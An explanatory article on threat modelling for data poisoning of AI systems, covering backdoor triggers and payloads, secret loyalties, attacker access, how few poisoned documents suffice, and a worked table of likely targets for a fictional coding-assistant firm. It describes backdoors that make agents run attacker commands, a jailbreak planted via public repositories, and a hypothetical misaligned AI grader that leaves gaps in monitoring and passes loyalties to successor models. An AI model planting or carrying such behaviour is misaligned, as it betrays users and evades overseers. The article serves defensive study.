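# Threat modelling for data poisoning: identifying the likely targets of an attack on an AI system

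## What a poisoning attack can aim at

Data poisoning is the deliberate alteration or addition of training data to change how the trained model behaves. Training data are the examples from which a machine-learning system learns. A spam filter learns from old emails labelled "spam" or "legitimate", and a chatbot learns from trillions of words of text, much of it from the public web. An attacker who corrupts these examples usually has a specific goal. Threat modelling is the defender's attempt to work out in advance who might attack, what they could reach and what they would want.

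A large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, is trained in two stages, and an attacker can poison either. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection from the internet. In post-training, the developer turns it into a usable assistant, largely by fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of chosen examples. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) judge pretraining the more practical target for an outsider, because developers often check their fine-tuning data by hand but nobody can check the trillions of words used in pretraining. The UK AI Security Institute notes in *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale* that almost anyone can write text that ends up in the pretraining collection. In *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Fendley,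 Staley and colleagues (2025) use a separate term, model poisoning, for attacks that alter the training procedure itself.

Many poisoning attacks plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only under a certain condition, called the trigger. The trigger can be anything from a fixed phrase to a kind of situation. The payload is what the model does once triggered. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) gave an early example from face recognition, in which the trigger was a particular pair of reading glasses. The poisoned system identified anyone wearing them as one chosen person, such as an employee with access to the building. A different pair of glasses did not have this effect.

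Some poisoning has no trigger. Zhang and colleagues also trained models to prefer one product to another (their example is HP printers over Epson ones), and this bias could affect any user who asked for a comparison.

### Indiscriminate and targeted attacks

An attacker can degrade a model generally or change a chosen part of its behaviour. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues did both to the spam filter SpamBayes in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008). In their indiscriminate attack, the attacker controlled about 1% of the training messages, and the filter threw out so much legitimate mail that most users would gain nothing by keeping it on, and a user who turns it off sees all the advertising. Their targeted attack left the filter working, but a well-informed attacker could keep a chosen email out of the inbox 90% of the time. They give the example of a contractor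 who wants to prevent a customer from seeing competing bids.

In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) calls indiscriminate attacks availability poisoning. It keeps "targeted poisoning" for attacks that change the output on a small number of chosen inputs, and treats backdoors separately. For a defender, the main difference is how easy the attacks are to detect. NIST says availability attacks do so much damage that they can usually be detected from standard performance figures, but describes targeted ones as "notoriously challenging to defend against".

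The division between targeted and untargeted attacks fits text generation less well than it fits spam filters. A poisoned classifier can only return a wrong label, but a poisoned language model can change a word, a tone or an opinion, and Fendley and colleagues concluded that the two categories do not cover all the cases. Gibberish, a common payload in experiments, is general damage, but a trigger confines it to the occasions the attacker chooses.

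### The meanings of "target"

Authors use the word "target" for different things. Chen and colleagues use it for the label that the system wrongly returns. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, use it for the input that the system gets wrong. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, use it for the model itself when the attacker aims to spoil the model's quality. A defender also needs to consider the victim (the person, group or organisation that the changed behaviour harms) and the principal (the actor whose interests it serves).

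All of these can be applied to an example from Hammoudeh and Lowd, in which a retailer poisons a spam filter so that it marks a competitor's emails as spam.

- **System and stage.** The retailer attacks the spam filter, at whichever round of training takes in the corrupted examples.
- **Input or class.** The emails whose treatment changes are the competitor's. They arrive exactly as the competitor wrote them, so the retailer has no trigger to insert.
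- **Payload.** The filter returns the label "spam" for legitimate mail.
- **Victim.** The competitor loses business. So, in a smaller way, do customers who wanted to read its offers.
- **Principal.** The changed behaviour serves the retailer, who in this story is also the attacker. It could equally have paid somebody else to do the work.

The answers are useful for different jobs. A defender can use the input to decide which emails to test, and the payload to work out what a failure would look like. The victim, such as a company whose customers have stopped replying, is the party most likely to notice a problem. An investigator interested in motive would start with the principal.

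In the spam filter example, one firm's loss is the other's gain, so an investigator could guess the principal from the victim. That is harder with language models. Graf and colleagues trained models on text that favoured one of two rivals, such as Boeing over Airbus or Pfizer over Moderna, and measured whether the models came to favour it too. The companies were only examples and had no part in the experiment. But suppose a deployed chatbot had learned to favour Pfizer, and a patient asked it which company's vaccine had fewer side effects. The payload is a slanted recommendation. The principal is Pfizer in the sense that the answer serves its interests, even if the attacker were a speculator who held its shares and the company knew nothing. Moderna and the patient are both victims, but the patient is not a competitor, so asking who would want to mislead patients would not help a defender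 identify the principal.

A secret loyalty is a model's undisclosed disposition to advance a particular principal's interests. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) built an example, a model that encouraged certain users to take extreme actions that would benefit one politician.

The payload alone is often weak evidence about the principal. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a publisher could want a gibberish backdoor to protect its copyright by stopping chatbots from using its pages. Graf and colleagues describe much the same payload as a way to keep users from getting useful answers on chosen topics, which would suit a censor.

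A trigger can reveal more about the intended victim. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied agents, which are AI systems that carry out actions on a computer. Their payload was a command that downloads and runs a program chosen by the attacker. One of their triggers was any file path containing the name of the AI company Anthropic. Such paths could occur on that company's own machines without the attacker putting them there, so choosing this trigger in effect makes the company the victim.

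### Why the defender needs a target in mind

Developers ordinarily check a new model by its average score on a set of test questions, and a targeted attack barely changes that average. If the test set for a spam filter holds 10,000 emails and five of them come from the competitor, misfiling all five lowers accuracy by 0.05 percentage points. The attacker wants the effect to be this small. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), who used the retailer example before Hammoudeh and Lowd did, observed in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* that the retailer would not want to make the filter useless or alert the victim.

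Their own experiment used an image classifier that told dogs from fish. They ran 1,099 separate attacks, each meant to make the classifier mislabel one chosen picture, and all of them succeeded. Overall accuracy, originally 99.5%, fell by 0.2% on average and by 0.4% at worst. The conditions favoured the attacker, since the researchers retrained only the last layer of the network, and attacks on fully retrained networks succeeded less often. Poisoning also had little effect on average performance in Hu and colleagues' experiments, where the largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, against 58.3% for a clean model of the same size. On ordinary command-line tasks, the poisoned agents produced the malicious command in 0.0% of samples. When the request contained the file-path trigger and the largest agent tried each prompt 32 times, it produced the command at least once on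 92.7% of prompts.

A defender cannot realistically try every possible trigger. Language models read text in tokens, which are roughly words or pieces of words, and a vocabulary can contain some 200,000 of them. That allows 8 quadrillion three-token sequences, which would take about 250 years to test at a million prompts a second. Even this assumes that the trigger is a short, fixed string. Fendley and colleagues describe triggers that are concepts or features of style, such as an unusual sentence structure, and equally loose payloads, such as working an insult into the answer. There is no obvious limit to the number of concepts a defender would have to test. The defender would also have to recognise the payload, which is difficult when it is something like a mild preference for one vaccine maker that does not look like a malfunction.

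A good guess about the target reduces the number of tests needed to find a backdoor. The file-path backdoor worked about as well on paths that had never appeared in the poisoned data as on those that had, so a tester did not need the exact string. A tester who ran the largest agent on that company's files and watched its commands would probably have seen the payload within a few dozen attempts. Defenders without a guess have to rely on target identification, which means inferring from the data or the model which inputs or behaviours the attacker meant to change.

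### How much poison an attack needs

Earlier research on pretraining usually measured what an attacker needed to poison as a share of the training data. Zhang and colleagues, for example, mostly assumed that the attacker controlled 0.1% of it. For a large model that is a huge amount of text, so it seemed that poisoning would become less practical as models grew.

In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues reported in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* that an attack's success depends on the absolute number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training data. They trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data. The documents were meant to create a backdoor that made the model produce gibberish after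 a trigger phrase. A hundred documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest models read more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest.

Those 250 documents come to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. Under the 0.1% assumption, the attacker would have needed around 260 million tokens, about 600 times as many. One likely reason so few documents are enough is that larger models learn from fewer examples, which offsets the dilution. Defenders can therefore no longer dismiss an attacker merely because that attacker could never control a noticeable fraction of the web.

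The figure of 250 documents applies to one payload, gibberish, which is easy for a model to produce. Souly and colleagues also found that the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data when the payload was a switch from English to German, and when they fine-tuned models to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. These were separate, smaller experiments, and all of them concerned backdoors, so they provide no direct evidence about a bias without a trigger. The team did not test whether the pretraining backdoors would survive realistic post-training, and further training on clean text gradually weakened the German one. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) seems right that the result makes poisoning of the data supply more plausible but does not prove that 250 documents could plant a complex data-stealing behaviour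 in a frontier model.

Later experiments with more harmful payloads support this. The number of poisoned examples mattered again, but the threshold was different. *SilentCall* (2026), which studies hidden actions in fine-tuned agents, found that no backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, whatever their share of the data, and that success became common only from about 1,000.

Hu and colleagues planted their command-running payload in pretraining, then put the model through full, clean post-training. With 2,500 poisoned documents and a rare string as the trigger, the payload appeared on 1.4% of prompts, even with 32 tries at each. With 200 times as much poison, it appeared on 20%. Each figure comes from a single training run. The total amount of training text stayed the same, so the number of poisoned documents and their share of the text rose together, and their effects can't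 be separated.

The effect of model size on the danger is also unclear. In Hu and colleagues' main experiment, the file-path trigger worked on 13.1% of prompts in the smallest model and 92.7% in the largest. Graf and colleagues found the reverse for their bias between companies after fine-tuning the models on clean data. Their smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, while their two largest kept less than 15%. In the largest, with poison at 0.1% of the training text, the final preference for the favoured company was 54.0%, compared with 51.3% in a clean model. Perhaps ordinary fine-tuning weakens a general opinion but leaves a triggered behaviour intact because it never activates the trigger. This is only a guess, because the two experiments differ in many other respects.

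## Describing the possible attackers and their access

A threat model is the written result of threat modelling for one system. It records what needs protecting, who might attack, and what each attacker wants, knows and can change. In the spam filter example, the delivery of legitimate mail needs protecting. The retailer wants a competitor's offers to disappear. It knows what those offers look like because anyone can subscribe to them, and it can influence the filter's training only by sending email.

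An attacker's knowledge and access limit what it can aim at. A retailer that can only send email cannot rewrite the filter's code, so the defender can ignore any harm from the retailer that would require this. An engineer at the company that makes the filter could do far more, and would probably have different motives. A defender who starts from frightening outcomes rather than from attackers' knowledge and access can easily spend effort on harms that nobody can cause.

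### What general frameworks provide

Software engineers were modelling threats long before data poisoning became a concern for chatbots. STRIDE, a checklist that Microsoft engineers devised in the late 1990s, covers six kinds of threat to a component: spoofing, tampering, repudiation (denying one's actions), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. An engineer who applies it to a training pipeline will classify poisoning as tampering, and the entry will be the same whether the tampering favours a vaccine maker or lets a thief into a bank. An attack tree has the attacker's goal at its root and the ways of reaching it as branches. It helps the defender find the cheapest way to reach the goal, but the defender has to supply the goal.

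The NIST taxonomy is more specific to machine learning. For predictive systems such as spam filters, NIST considers whether an attacker can alter training data, set its labels, change the model or the source code, control the inputs to the finished model, or only send it queries. It separately grades how much the attacker knows, from "white-box" attackers, who know everything about the system, including its training data, to "black-box" attackers, who know little or nothing.

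A defender's chance of guessing a trigger depends heavily on whether the attacker can control the finished model's inputs. NIST describes backdoors as the only attacks in the literature that require control of both the training data and the later inputs, because the attacker has to present the trigger. Hu and colleagues' file-path backdoor is an exception, since a victim's own files can contain the trigger. An attacker who can put text in front of the finished model can use any password as the trigger, which a defender won't guess. Someone without that access needs a trigger that the victim will supply unprompted, such as the name of a company or its software, which a defender has some chance of guessing.

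The US non-profit MITRE maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems, which has separate entries for different routes. *Poison Training Data* covers attackers who alter data or labels, either through a supplier or after breaking in. *Publish Poisoned Datasets* and *Publish Poisoned Models* cover people who upload corrupted material for others to download. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of software security risks, concentrates more on effects. Its *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning* (2025) mentions harms such as biased output, data theft and hidden command execution. It comes closest to identifying who is behind an attack in a scenario where "a malicious actor or competitor" creates false documents for training.

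OWASP updated its LLM Top 10 list in August 2026. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security company's summary of the changes, poisoning fell from fourth place to fifth and the entry now includes the subversion of fine-tuning. A vote among practitioners counted for three-quarters of the ranking and recorded incidents for one quarter, so the position mostly reflects how worried practitioners are about poisoning in general. That doesn't help a bank work out what an attacker would want from it. General frameworks reasonably don't specify targets, because organisations as different as banks and hospitals use them, so defenders have to identify the likely targets from knowledge of their own systems, customers and enemies.

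### Attackers and what they can reach

Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, profile four kinds of attacker: states, insiders, misaligned AI systems and terrorist groups. They note that post-training data is mostly private, so most outsiders can poison only the pretraining data.

An attacker who publishes anonymously on the web cannot know whether a page will survive the developer's filters or have the intended effect. Banerjee and Aarne call this approach "spray and pray", and expect terrorist groups with small budgets to rely on it. They cite a success from 2025, when a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that were used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek R1. The resulting weakness let users bypass the model's safety guardrails. A general payload like this suits an attacker with little control because it doesn't depend on reaching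 a particular victim.

Outsiders can occasionally influence post-training as well. When a developer trains on users' ratings, every account holder can slightly affect how the model behaves, and Banerjee and Aarne point out that attackers could use this to shift the model's opinions gradually.

Uploading a finished model gives an attacker much more control than publishing a web page, because the uploader chooses how the model is trained. The uploader does not choose who downloads it, but the audience can be large. Vectra AI's *Data poisoning*, a security company's guide, describes a malicious package that reached the top of the trending list on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, in May 2026. The package installed a program that steals information such as passwords. This attack used malware rather than corrupted training data, but a poisoned model could spread in the same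 way.

The case is also a reason to question why Banerjee and Aarne leave criminals off their list of main attackers. They argue that ransomware and data theft pay better and require less skill. This seems plausible for the largest models, which they focus on. But a gang that already breaks into banks might well want a coding assistant that writes weak login code for those banks, and a smaller company that builds on downloaded models shouldn't rule out such an attack.

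Data contractors are firms that developers pay to write or label training examples. Their staff have access to fine-tuning data without working for the developer. They usually know what the examples are for, but may not know who will use the finished product. Banerjee and Aarne recommend extra scrutiny of data from such firms, and say that suppliers still lack good ways to prove that their data is clean. OWASP advises developers to vet data vendors rigorously.

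A developer's employees have the best access. They may be able to read the filtering software and see which examples it removes. Banerjee and Aarne suspect that companies check post-training data less carefully than web data because they expect attacks to come from outside. Engineers handle the data directly, while executives can override security controls, present unusual access as a business need and influence the internal review. An executive might also want the model to serve them personally. A threat model that covers only junior staff would miss an attack by an executive, and so might an audit team that reports to that executive.

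States can use any of these routes. They can publish web pages, compromise a supplier, break into a network or recruit an employee. Banerjee and Aarne consider them the most likely attackers, because they have strong motives, large budgets and a record of sabotaging critical technology. But discovery would harm their diplomatic relations and perhaps provoke retaliation, and even states know of only so many secret software flaws to exploit. They would probably save their best access for valuable victims, so a company that supplies an army is at greater risk than one that makes games.

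The attacker could also be an AI system. Developers use existing models to write training examples and to grade a new model's answers during reinforcement learning, in which the new model learns to produce answers that score well. A misaligned model, one with goals its developer did not intend, could use either job to influence its successor. Banerjee and Aarne judged that models at the time probably lacked the intelligence and awareness of their situation to do this. They thought this could change in the near future, and models have improved considerably since.

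In *Insider Training*, Draganov, Bhongade and colleagues simulated a corrupt grader. The training was officially meant to make a model more concise, but the grader also rewarded praise for a chosen subject, either the United Kingdom or turkeys. The training could achieve both at once. The researchers wrote the secret scoring rule themselves and added prompts to help it work, so the experiment tests what a grader's access would allow and is not evidence that a model would choose to use it this way. They also assumed that the defender knew the training's official purpose but not the attacker's aim or route, which is about where most real defenders would start.

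### Secret loyalties

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) starts its threat model from the principal, the actor the AI is loyal to. The principal might be a hostile state, an executive at an AI company or some other powerful actor. The paper defines a secret loyalty as one that somebody instilled deliberately, without telling the people who operate, audit or use the model. It excludes open loyalties, such as those a developer writes into its published rules for the model, because customers and the public can object to them.

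This definition of secret loyalty requires intent, so it excludes some troubling cases. In July 2025, people discovered that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, was looking up Musk's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said it had not intended this. If so, Grok 4 had no secret loyalty under this definition, although it behaved as a tester would expect a secretly loyal model to behave.

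*A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a summary from Forethought, a research organisation that studies advanced AI, defines two axes along which secret loyalties vary. Activation breadth runs from a narrow trigger defined by the attacker to the model continuously judging whether the situation calls for action. Action space breadth runs from one action fixed in advance to anything the model judges would help the principal. A model that runs one malicious command when it sees one company's file paths is narrow on both axes. A model that looks for chances to recommend one firm's product in every conversation has broad activation but a narrow range of actions. A model at the broad end of both axes would work for its principal all the time and choose its own ways of doing so.

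If both axes are narrow, a defender can list particular inputs and behaviours to look for. When both are broad, the inputs and behaviours vary, and only the principal stays the same. Kwon and colleagues regard having this constant target as an advantage over dealing with misalignment that emerges by accident, where the model's goal might be anything. A tester can check whether a model treats one politician differently from comparable politicians, although there are a great many possible principals to try.

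Knowing the principal is less useful against one of the attacks that Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) considers most worrying, in which a password removes the model's safety guardrails and makes it follow whatever instructions come next. The model would serve anyone who knew the password, so comparing how it treats different people would reveal nothing. The other two attacks in the note are secret loyalties, one that needs a password and one that is always active. Forethought thinks such attacks could become catastrophic once AI systems match human experts at AI research, because a model with a secret loyalty could then pass it on to the models it helps to build.

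### How much the defender controls

The defender's access also varies, and Forethought describes three levels of it. Under Plan A, an AI company prevents anyone from replacing a widely used model with a version that has different parameters or different standing instructions. It also audits the trained model, by testing its behaviour and examining its internal workings, and keeps a tamper-proof record of all the training data. Plan B is the same without the data record. Under Plan C, the company only audits the model, and cannot be sure that the audited model is the one its customers use. In January 2026, Forethought suspected that the leading AI companies were at Plan C.

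A defender at Plan A can search the training data for signs of a target, and return to it after an incident. A defender at Plan B can examine only the model, so a good guess about the target helps more. Forethought suggests that Plan B researchers could tell the defending team the attacker's exact aim, such as loyalty to President Macron, to see whether the team can find the problem even with that help. Forethought was fairly optimistic about the models of the time, and thought that behavioural tests could probably catch a secret loyalty. In May, Lamerton and Roger reported less encouraging results. Detection improved once auditors knew the principal, but remained low overall.

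Plan C changes the threat model more fundamentally, because an attacker with the right access does not need to poison anything. He can train a disloyal copy separately and substitute it for the real system. Better tests would not help, since nobody would run them on the substitute. Forethought treats this as an ordinary information security problem and would give Plan C only about 5% of additional research effort, compared with 55% for Plan B and 40% for Plan A.

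### A worked example

Suppose a small company called Brackenware sells a coding assistant to three banks and a maker of military radios. It downloads a base model from a public site and fine-tunes it on examples from both a data contractor and its own engineers. It then uses reinforcement learning, with another AI model as the grader. It does not train on customers' ratings, and the contractor does not know who the customers are.

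| Attacker | Access | Likely aim | Targets implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous web publisher | Public code that the base model's developer may have collected | Get more people to install the publisher's software | **Input:** requests for a tool to do a common job. **Behaviour:** recommends the publisher's software. **Victim:** anyone who installs it. **Principal:** the publisher |
| Uploader of the base model | All of the base model's training, but none of Brackenware's | Break into companies and sell the access | **Input:** requests for login code. **Behaviour:** writes code with a known weakness. **Victim:** any company that uses the code. **Principal:** a criminal gang |
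| Employee of the data contractor | Some of the fine-tuning examples | Earn a bribe from a cloud provider | **Input:** questions about where to host software. **Behaviour:** favours one provider. **Victim:** customers and rival providers. **Principal:** the provider that paid |
| Brackenware engineer with a grievance | All fine-tuning data, and the customer list | Embarrass the company | **Input:** work for its largest bank. **Behaviour:** makes costly mistakes. **Victim:** Brackenware and the bank. **Principal:** the engineer |
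| State that has recruited an engineer | The same, plus intelligence about the customers | Listen to military communications | **Input:** the radio maker's code. **Behaviour:** adds subtle security flaws. **Victim:** the radio maker and the armies it supplies. **Principal:** the state |
| Misaligned AI grader | Scores during reinforcement learning | Avoid supervision | **Input:** requests for software that monitors AI systems. **Behaviour:** leaves gaps in the monitoring. **Victim:** whoever relies on it. **Principal:** the grader |

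The aims are guesses, and each attacker could have others. Still, the table gives a tester specific things to try, such as asking for login code and checking it for weaknesses. It also shows that attackers with the same access can have different targets. The disgruntled engineer and the recruited engineer can alter the same data, but the first would probably attack the largest customer and the second the military customer.

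Changing one assumption about access can add targets. If Brackenware starts to train on customers' ratings, anyone with an account can influence post-training, including an employee of a rival toolmaker. The rival becomes a possible principal, and questions that compare coding tools become an input to test. Without the ratings, the rival would have to bribe somebody or hope that the base model's developer collected its web pages. Similarly, if Brackenware advertises which banks are its customers, the contractor's employee learns their names and could choose one as a trigger.

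Other changes remove targets. If Brackenware replaced the AI grader with automatic tests of whether the code works, the grader's targets would disappear from the table, provided that no AI system was writing the training examples either.

Access to the customers' files would give an attacker more choice of trigger. Suppose the disgruntled engineer also does support work and can add text to a bank's code. The victim and the harmful behaviour stay the same, but the engineer can now use an arbitrary password as the trigger. Testing the assistant on the bank's ordinary code would no longer be enough, and Brackenware would have to look for the harmful behaviour in other ways, such as searching its training data for examples.

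### Whether the assumed access is realistic

He, Xing and colleagues (2025) argue in *Multi-Faceted Studies on Data Poisoning can Advance LLM Development* that research on poisoning often assumes access that real attackers would struggle to get. They surveyed the threat models in published attacks on language models and found that most let the attacker insert or alter training data without a proper explanation of how. They say that developers clean web data thoroughly and supervise the creation of post-training data. They add that attackers lose control of the poison once training begins, and that later stages may dilute it.

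The evidence on dilution is mixed. The file-path backdoor described earlier survived full post-training, whereas most of the bias between companies faded. Cleaning makes an outsider's job harder, but it may not be enough. Banerjee and Aarne start from the finding that 250 documents can plant a backdoor, and calculate that if a filter caught 99.9% of the poison, the attacker would need a thousand times as many, or 250,000. That would still be only about 0.0003% of the training text of a very large model, though needing so many documents would probably defeat a casual attacker.

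NIST justifies generous assumptions about the attacker differently. It accepts that white-box attacks assume a great deal, but says researchers study them mainly to test systems against the worst case. A defence that holds against an attacker who knows everything should also hold against one who knows less. This is a good reason to run such tests, but it doesn't make the attacks likely, so a successful attack by a researcher with full access isn't enough to put a system on the list of likely targets.

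Draganov and colleagues shared the concern about realism and required their attacks to work within a training run that had a legitimate purpose, without damaging the model's general abilities. They still assumed an attacker with strong access, an insider who knew the defences, and their experiments poisoned between 12.5% and 100% of the examples in a dataset. The results therefore apply much more to a corrupt employee or grader than to a stranger on the web.

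Forethought proposes an experiment that varies the attacker's access. The defending team first fixes its methods, and the attacking team tries to beat them. If the attacking team fails, it gets more access in steps. It is first allowed to insert large amounts of poison at any point in training, then to practise against the defences, and then to see inside the partly trained model. A company would learn from such an experiment how much access an attack requires, and could compare that with the access its own staff and suppliers have.

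A company can often find out who had access to data it collected itself. Brackenware can find out who wrote each of its fine-tuning examples and who could have changed them. It can't do the same for the base model's training data, because large developers generally don't publish theirs. This secrecy is an obstacle for attackers, according to He and colleagues, but it also prevents Brackenware from checking whether an attacker overcame that obstacle.

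## Drawing up a list of likely targets

A candidate list is the set of targets a defender judges likely enough to test for. Each entry should give an input, a behaviour and a victim, and a principal if the defender can think of one. The table of Brackenware's possible attackers is a short list of this kind, made by asking who could reach the training data and what they would want. A defender can also start from what the finished system can do, or from attacks that have already happened. Each approach finds targets that the others miss.

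### Starting from motive and access

The most optimistic version of this approach concerns secret loyalties. An argument made in 2026 holds that only a small number of actors could plausibly be the principal of a secretly loyal model at a leading AI company, so auditors can test for them one by one. It has four premises:

1. Every secret loyalty has a principal.
2. An auditor can name the principal, and can therefore test how the model treats that person or organisation.
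3. Only certain actors could get the access needed to instil such a loyalty.
4. A loyal model would misbehave in fairly specific and predictable ways, so realistic tests could provoke the misbehaviour.

The high-priority principals would be senior officials in China, Russia, North Korea and Iran; officials in the US and allied governments who might misuse such a model; and the leaders of the AI companies. By one estimate, there are about 25 of them. Adding every technical employee with access to the training systems brings the total to between 500 and 2,000.

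A list of 25 has room for only one or two people from each government and company, so it would probably omit a defence minister who was plotting against a president. A longer list could address this, and a few hundred names would still be manageable. Suppose an auditor writes 40 situations in which a loyal model might favour its principal, runs each one with the suspected principal and with four comparable people, and repeats every version 50 times to average out chance. That makes 10,000 conversations per principal, or 250,000 for 25 principals and 20 million for 2,000. A large developer could afford either. However, the longer list would produce more false alarms. A test that flags 1% of innocent names would flag about 20 out of 2,000, and somebody would have to investigate them all.

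By definition, every secret loyalty has a principal, but many poisoning attacks don't create a loyalty. The password described earlier, which removes a model's safeguards, works for anyone who knows it, so an auditor who tested all 2,000 names without the password would find nothing. A backdoor that runs a malicious command on one company's computers also has no named beneficiary.

The short list of 25 names is still useful against loyalties, which are one dangerous kind of attack, but it is only part of a candidate list. Whoever planted the password is probably among the 2,000, which would help an investigator who had already found the backdoor, but not a tester who was still looking for it. An attacker can also lock a loyalty to a particular person behind a password. The auditor can then name the principal, but the model shows no favouritism until someone supplies the password.

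The auditor may not be able to name the principal. An attacker might want a model to favour a religion, a political movement or whoever commands the army. A tester can write questions about all of these, but fair comparisons are harder to find. The tester can compare a politician with others of similar rank, but a movement such as environmentalism has no obvious equivalent. Developers also train their models to have certain values, so a mild preference for a movement could have an innocent explanation. Loyalty to an office is also hard to test for, because the holder changes. A model loyal to whoever commands the army would have a new principal after a coup, and tests that used the old commander's name might miss the loyalty.

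The principal could also hide behind a front organisation. Suppose a state secretly funds a research institute and gets a model to promote the institute's reports. The state is the principal, but the model may have learned nothing about the connection, so it could pass every test of its attitude to the state's leaders.

A good reply to this objection is that making a model loyal to an obscure institute probably takes more poisoned data, in which an unfamiliar name appears suspiciously often. Large models have already learned who the main governments and companies are, what they want and how a supporter would behave, so an attacker only has to teach the loyalty. With an obscure institute, the attacker also has to teach the model who the institute is and what it wants. But this reply is most useful to a defender who can search the training data, and it doesn't work if the front is a real think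 tank that the model has already learned about.

The premise about access is the weakest. It limits who can carry out an attack, but the argument needs a limit on who can benefit. The cloud provider in the Brackenware example has no access to training data, but it can bribe a contractor's employee who has it. A hedge fund or a drug cartel could do the same at a leading AI company. The 500 to 2,000 insiders are possible attackers, but a much larger group of other people might pay or threaten them.

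One response, persuasive for coups but much less so for advertising, is that few actors could use a loyal AI on a large scale. A loyalty that helps somebody seize power would probably require long and skilled work inside the company, perhaps with help from the company's own AI systems, so a casual briber would achieve little. But thousands of firms would profit if a popular chatbot recommended their products. The estimate also applies only to a handful of leading companies. Brackenware downloaded its base model from a public site where anyone can upload, so it can't count the people who had access to the model.

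Misbehaviour is most predictable when the principal's ambitions are extreme. Somebody who hopes to take over a country with an AI's help may need the AI's loyalty to last until models are powerful enough. Each model would then have to pass the loyalty on to its successor, which it could do only by interfering with the successor's training, and a defender can watch for that. A model that helps its principal in small ways has far more options. It could soften a critical news summary or leave a rival off a list of suppliers, and it might do neither during a test.

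The behaviour may also depend on where the model runs. For example, a model could add bugs to software when running on American government computers but behave normally on Chinese ones. Questions about Chinese leaders wouldn't reveal this, but a test in a realistic copy of an American government system might.

The argument works fairly well for a leading developer or government agency that is worried about a seizure of power. Such a defender should list the 25 names and probably a few hundred more, because testing each one takes little effort. Other defenders can use the same reasoning but will arrive at different names. Brackenware could go through everyone with access to its data and ask who might bribe, recruit or threaten them, and what change to the assistant would make that worthwhile. Its list would include cloud providers, rival toolmakers and criminals who want to rob banks. It has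 little reason to test for loyalty to heads of government, except those whose armies might want to listen in on its customer's radios.

### Starting from what the system can do, and for whom

A defender can also set motives aside and ask what damage the system could do, who would suffer and when. A chatbot without tools can do harm only through what it tells people, but an agent that runs commands can also delete files, copy secrets or install a program. The consequences of those actions depend on whose computer the agent is using.

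The file-path experiment by Hu and colleagues, from Berkeley, the University of Illinois, Anthropic and elsewhere, shows why such a list is worth drawing up. They assumed an attacker who could only add text to the pretraining data, had no access to the victim's computer and didn't know how the developer would turn the model into an agent. They compared two triggers. One was a rare string of punctuation marks, which the attacker would have to put somewhere the agent would read it, such as a web page. The other was the file path containing Anthropic's name.

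Under the same conditions, the largest agent produced the malicious command on 92.7% of prompts containing the file path but only 10.5% of those containing the rare string. Part of the gap may come from the tests, which placed the rare string in text attached to an unrelated task and the file path in the user's request. Still, the file path was the more reliable trigger in this experiment, and using it required no access to the victim. This is a concern for organisations whose names appear throughout their own files.

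This was a demonstration, not an attack on Anthropic. The researchers trained the models themselves and invented all the file paths. In a real attack, the trigger would have pointed to the victim but not to whoever was behind the attack. A rival company, a foreign intelligence service, a gang of extortionists or an angry former employee could all have chosen it. The payload wouldn't have narrowed the possibilities much, because the attacker can replace the program that the command downloads at any time. One program could steal documents in March and another could wipe disks in April, without any change to the model.

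An auditor who started from the deployment would notice that the agent can run commands, that AI companies use such agents themselves, and that their file paths are likely to contain the company's name. An auditor working through a list of principals would have no particular reason to test the agent in a folder with an AI company's name. The obvious test is to run the agent in realistic copies of its main users' folders, which should include the developer's own, and see what commands it produces.

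A November 2026 article from Microsoft's security researchers and AI Red Team suggests behaviours to put on the list for a coding agent. In *Trained to betray*, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn that poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model) can trigger remote code execution and other malicious activities. Remote code execution means that an attacker runs a program of their choice on someone else's machine. The article covers the post-training supply chain, which is the material a company gets from others when it turns a model into a useful agent. The warning gives a defender a behaviour to test for and two possible sources of it, but the victim depends on who uses the agent.

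*Kerkoporta* (2026) demonstrated a backdoor that made a coding agent issue a tool call chosen by the attacker. A tool call is a model's request to run a command, edit a file or use another program. The researchers tested the attack in Claude Code, Codex and Pi, three harnesses, or programs that connect a model to its tools. They poisoned small Qwen models, so the results aren't evidence of a backdoor in the models that usually power those products. For each tool that an agent can call, a defender can ask whether a malicious call could leak information, corrupt it or make it unavailable.

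Suppose Brackenware's assistant can run commands, read private files, install software packages, review code and manage backups. The following entries come from asking how someone could misuse each ability against a particular customer.

| Ability | Input to test | Behaviour to look for | Victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run commands | Work in folders that contain a bank's name | Downloads and runs an outside program | That bank |
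| Read private files | The radio maker's encryption code | Sends a copy to an unknown address | The radio maker and the armies it supplies |
| Install packages | Requests for software that handles payments | Chooses an obscure package that steals passwords | The banks |
| Review code | Changes to the program that approves transfers | Approves a change with a serious flaw | The bank and its account holders |
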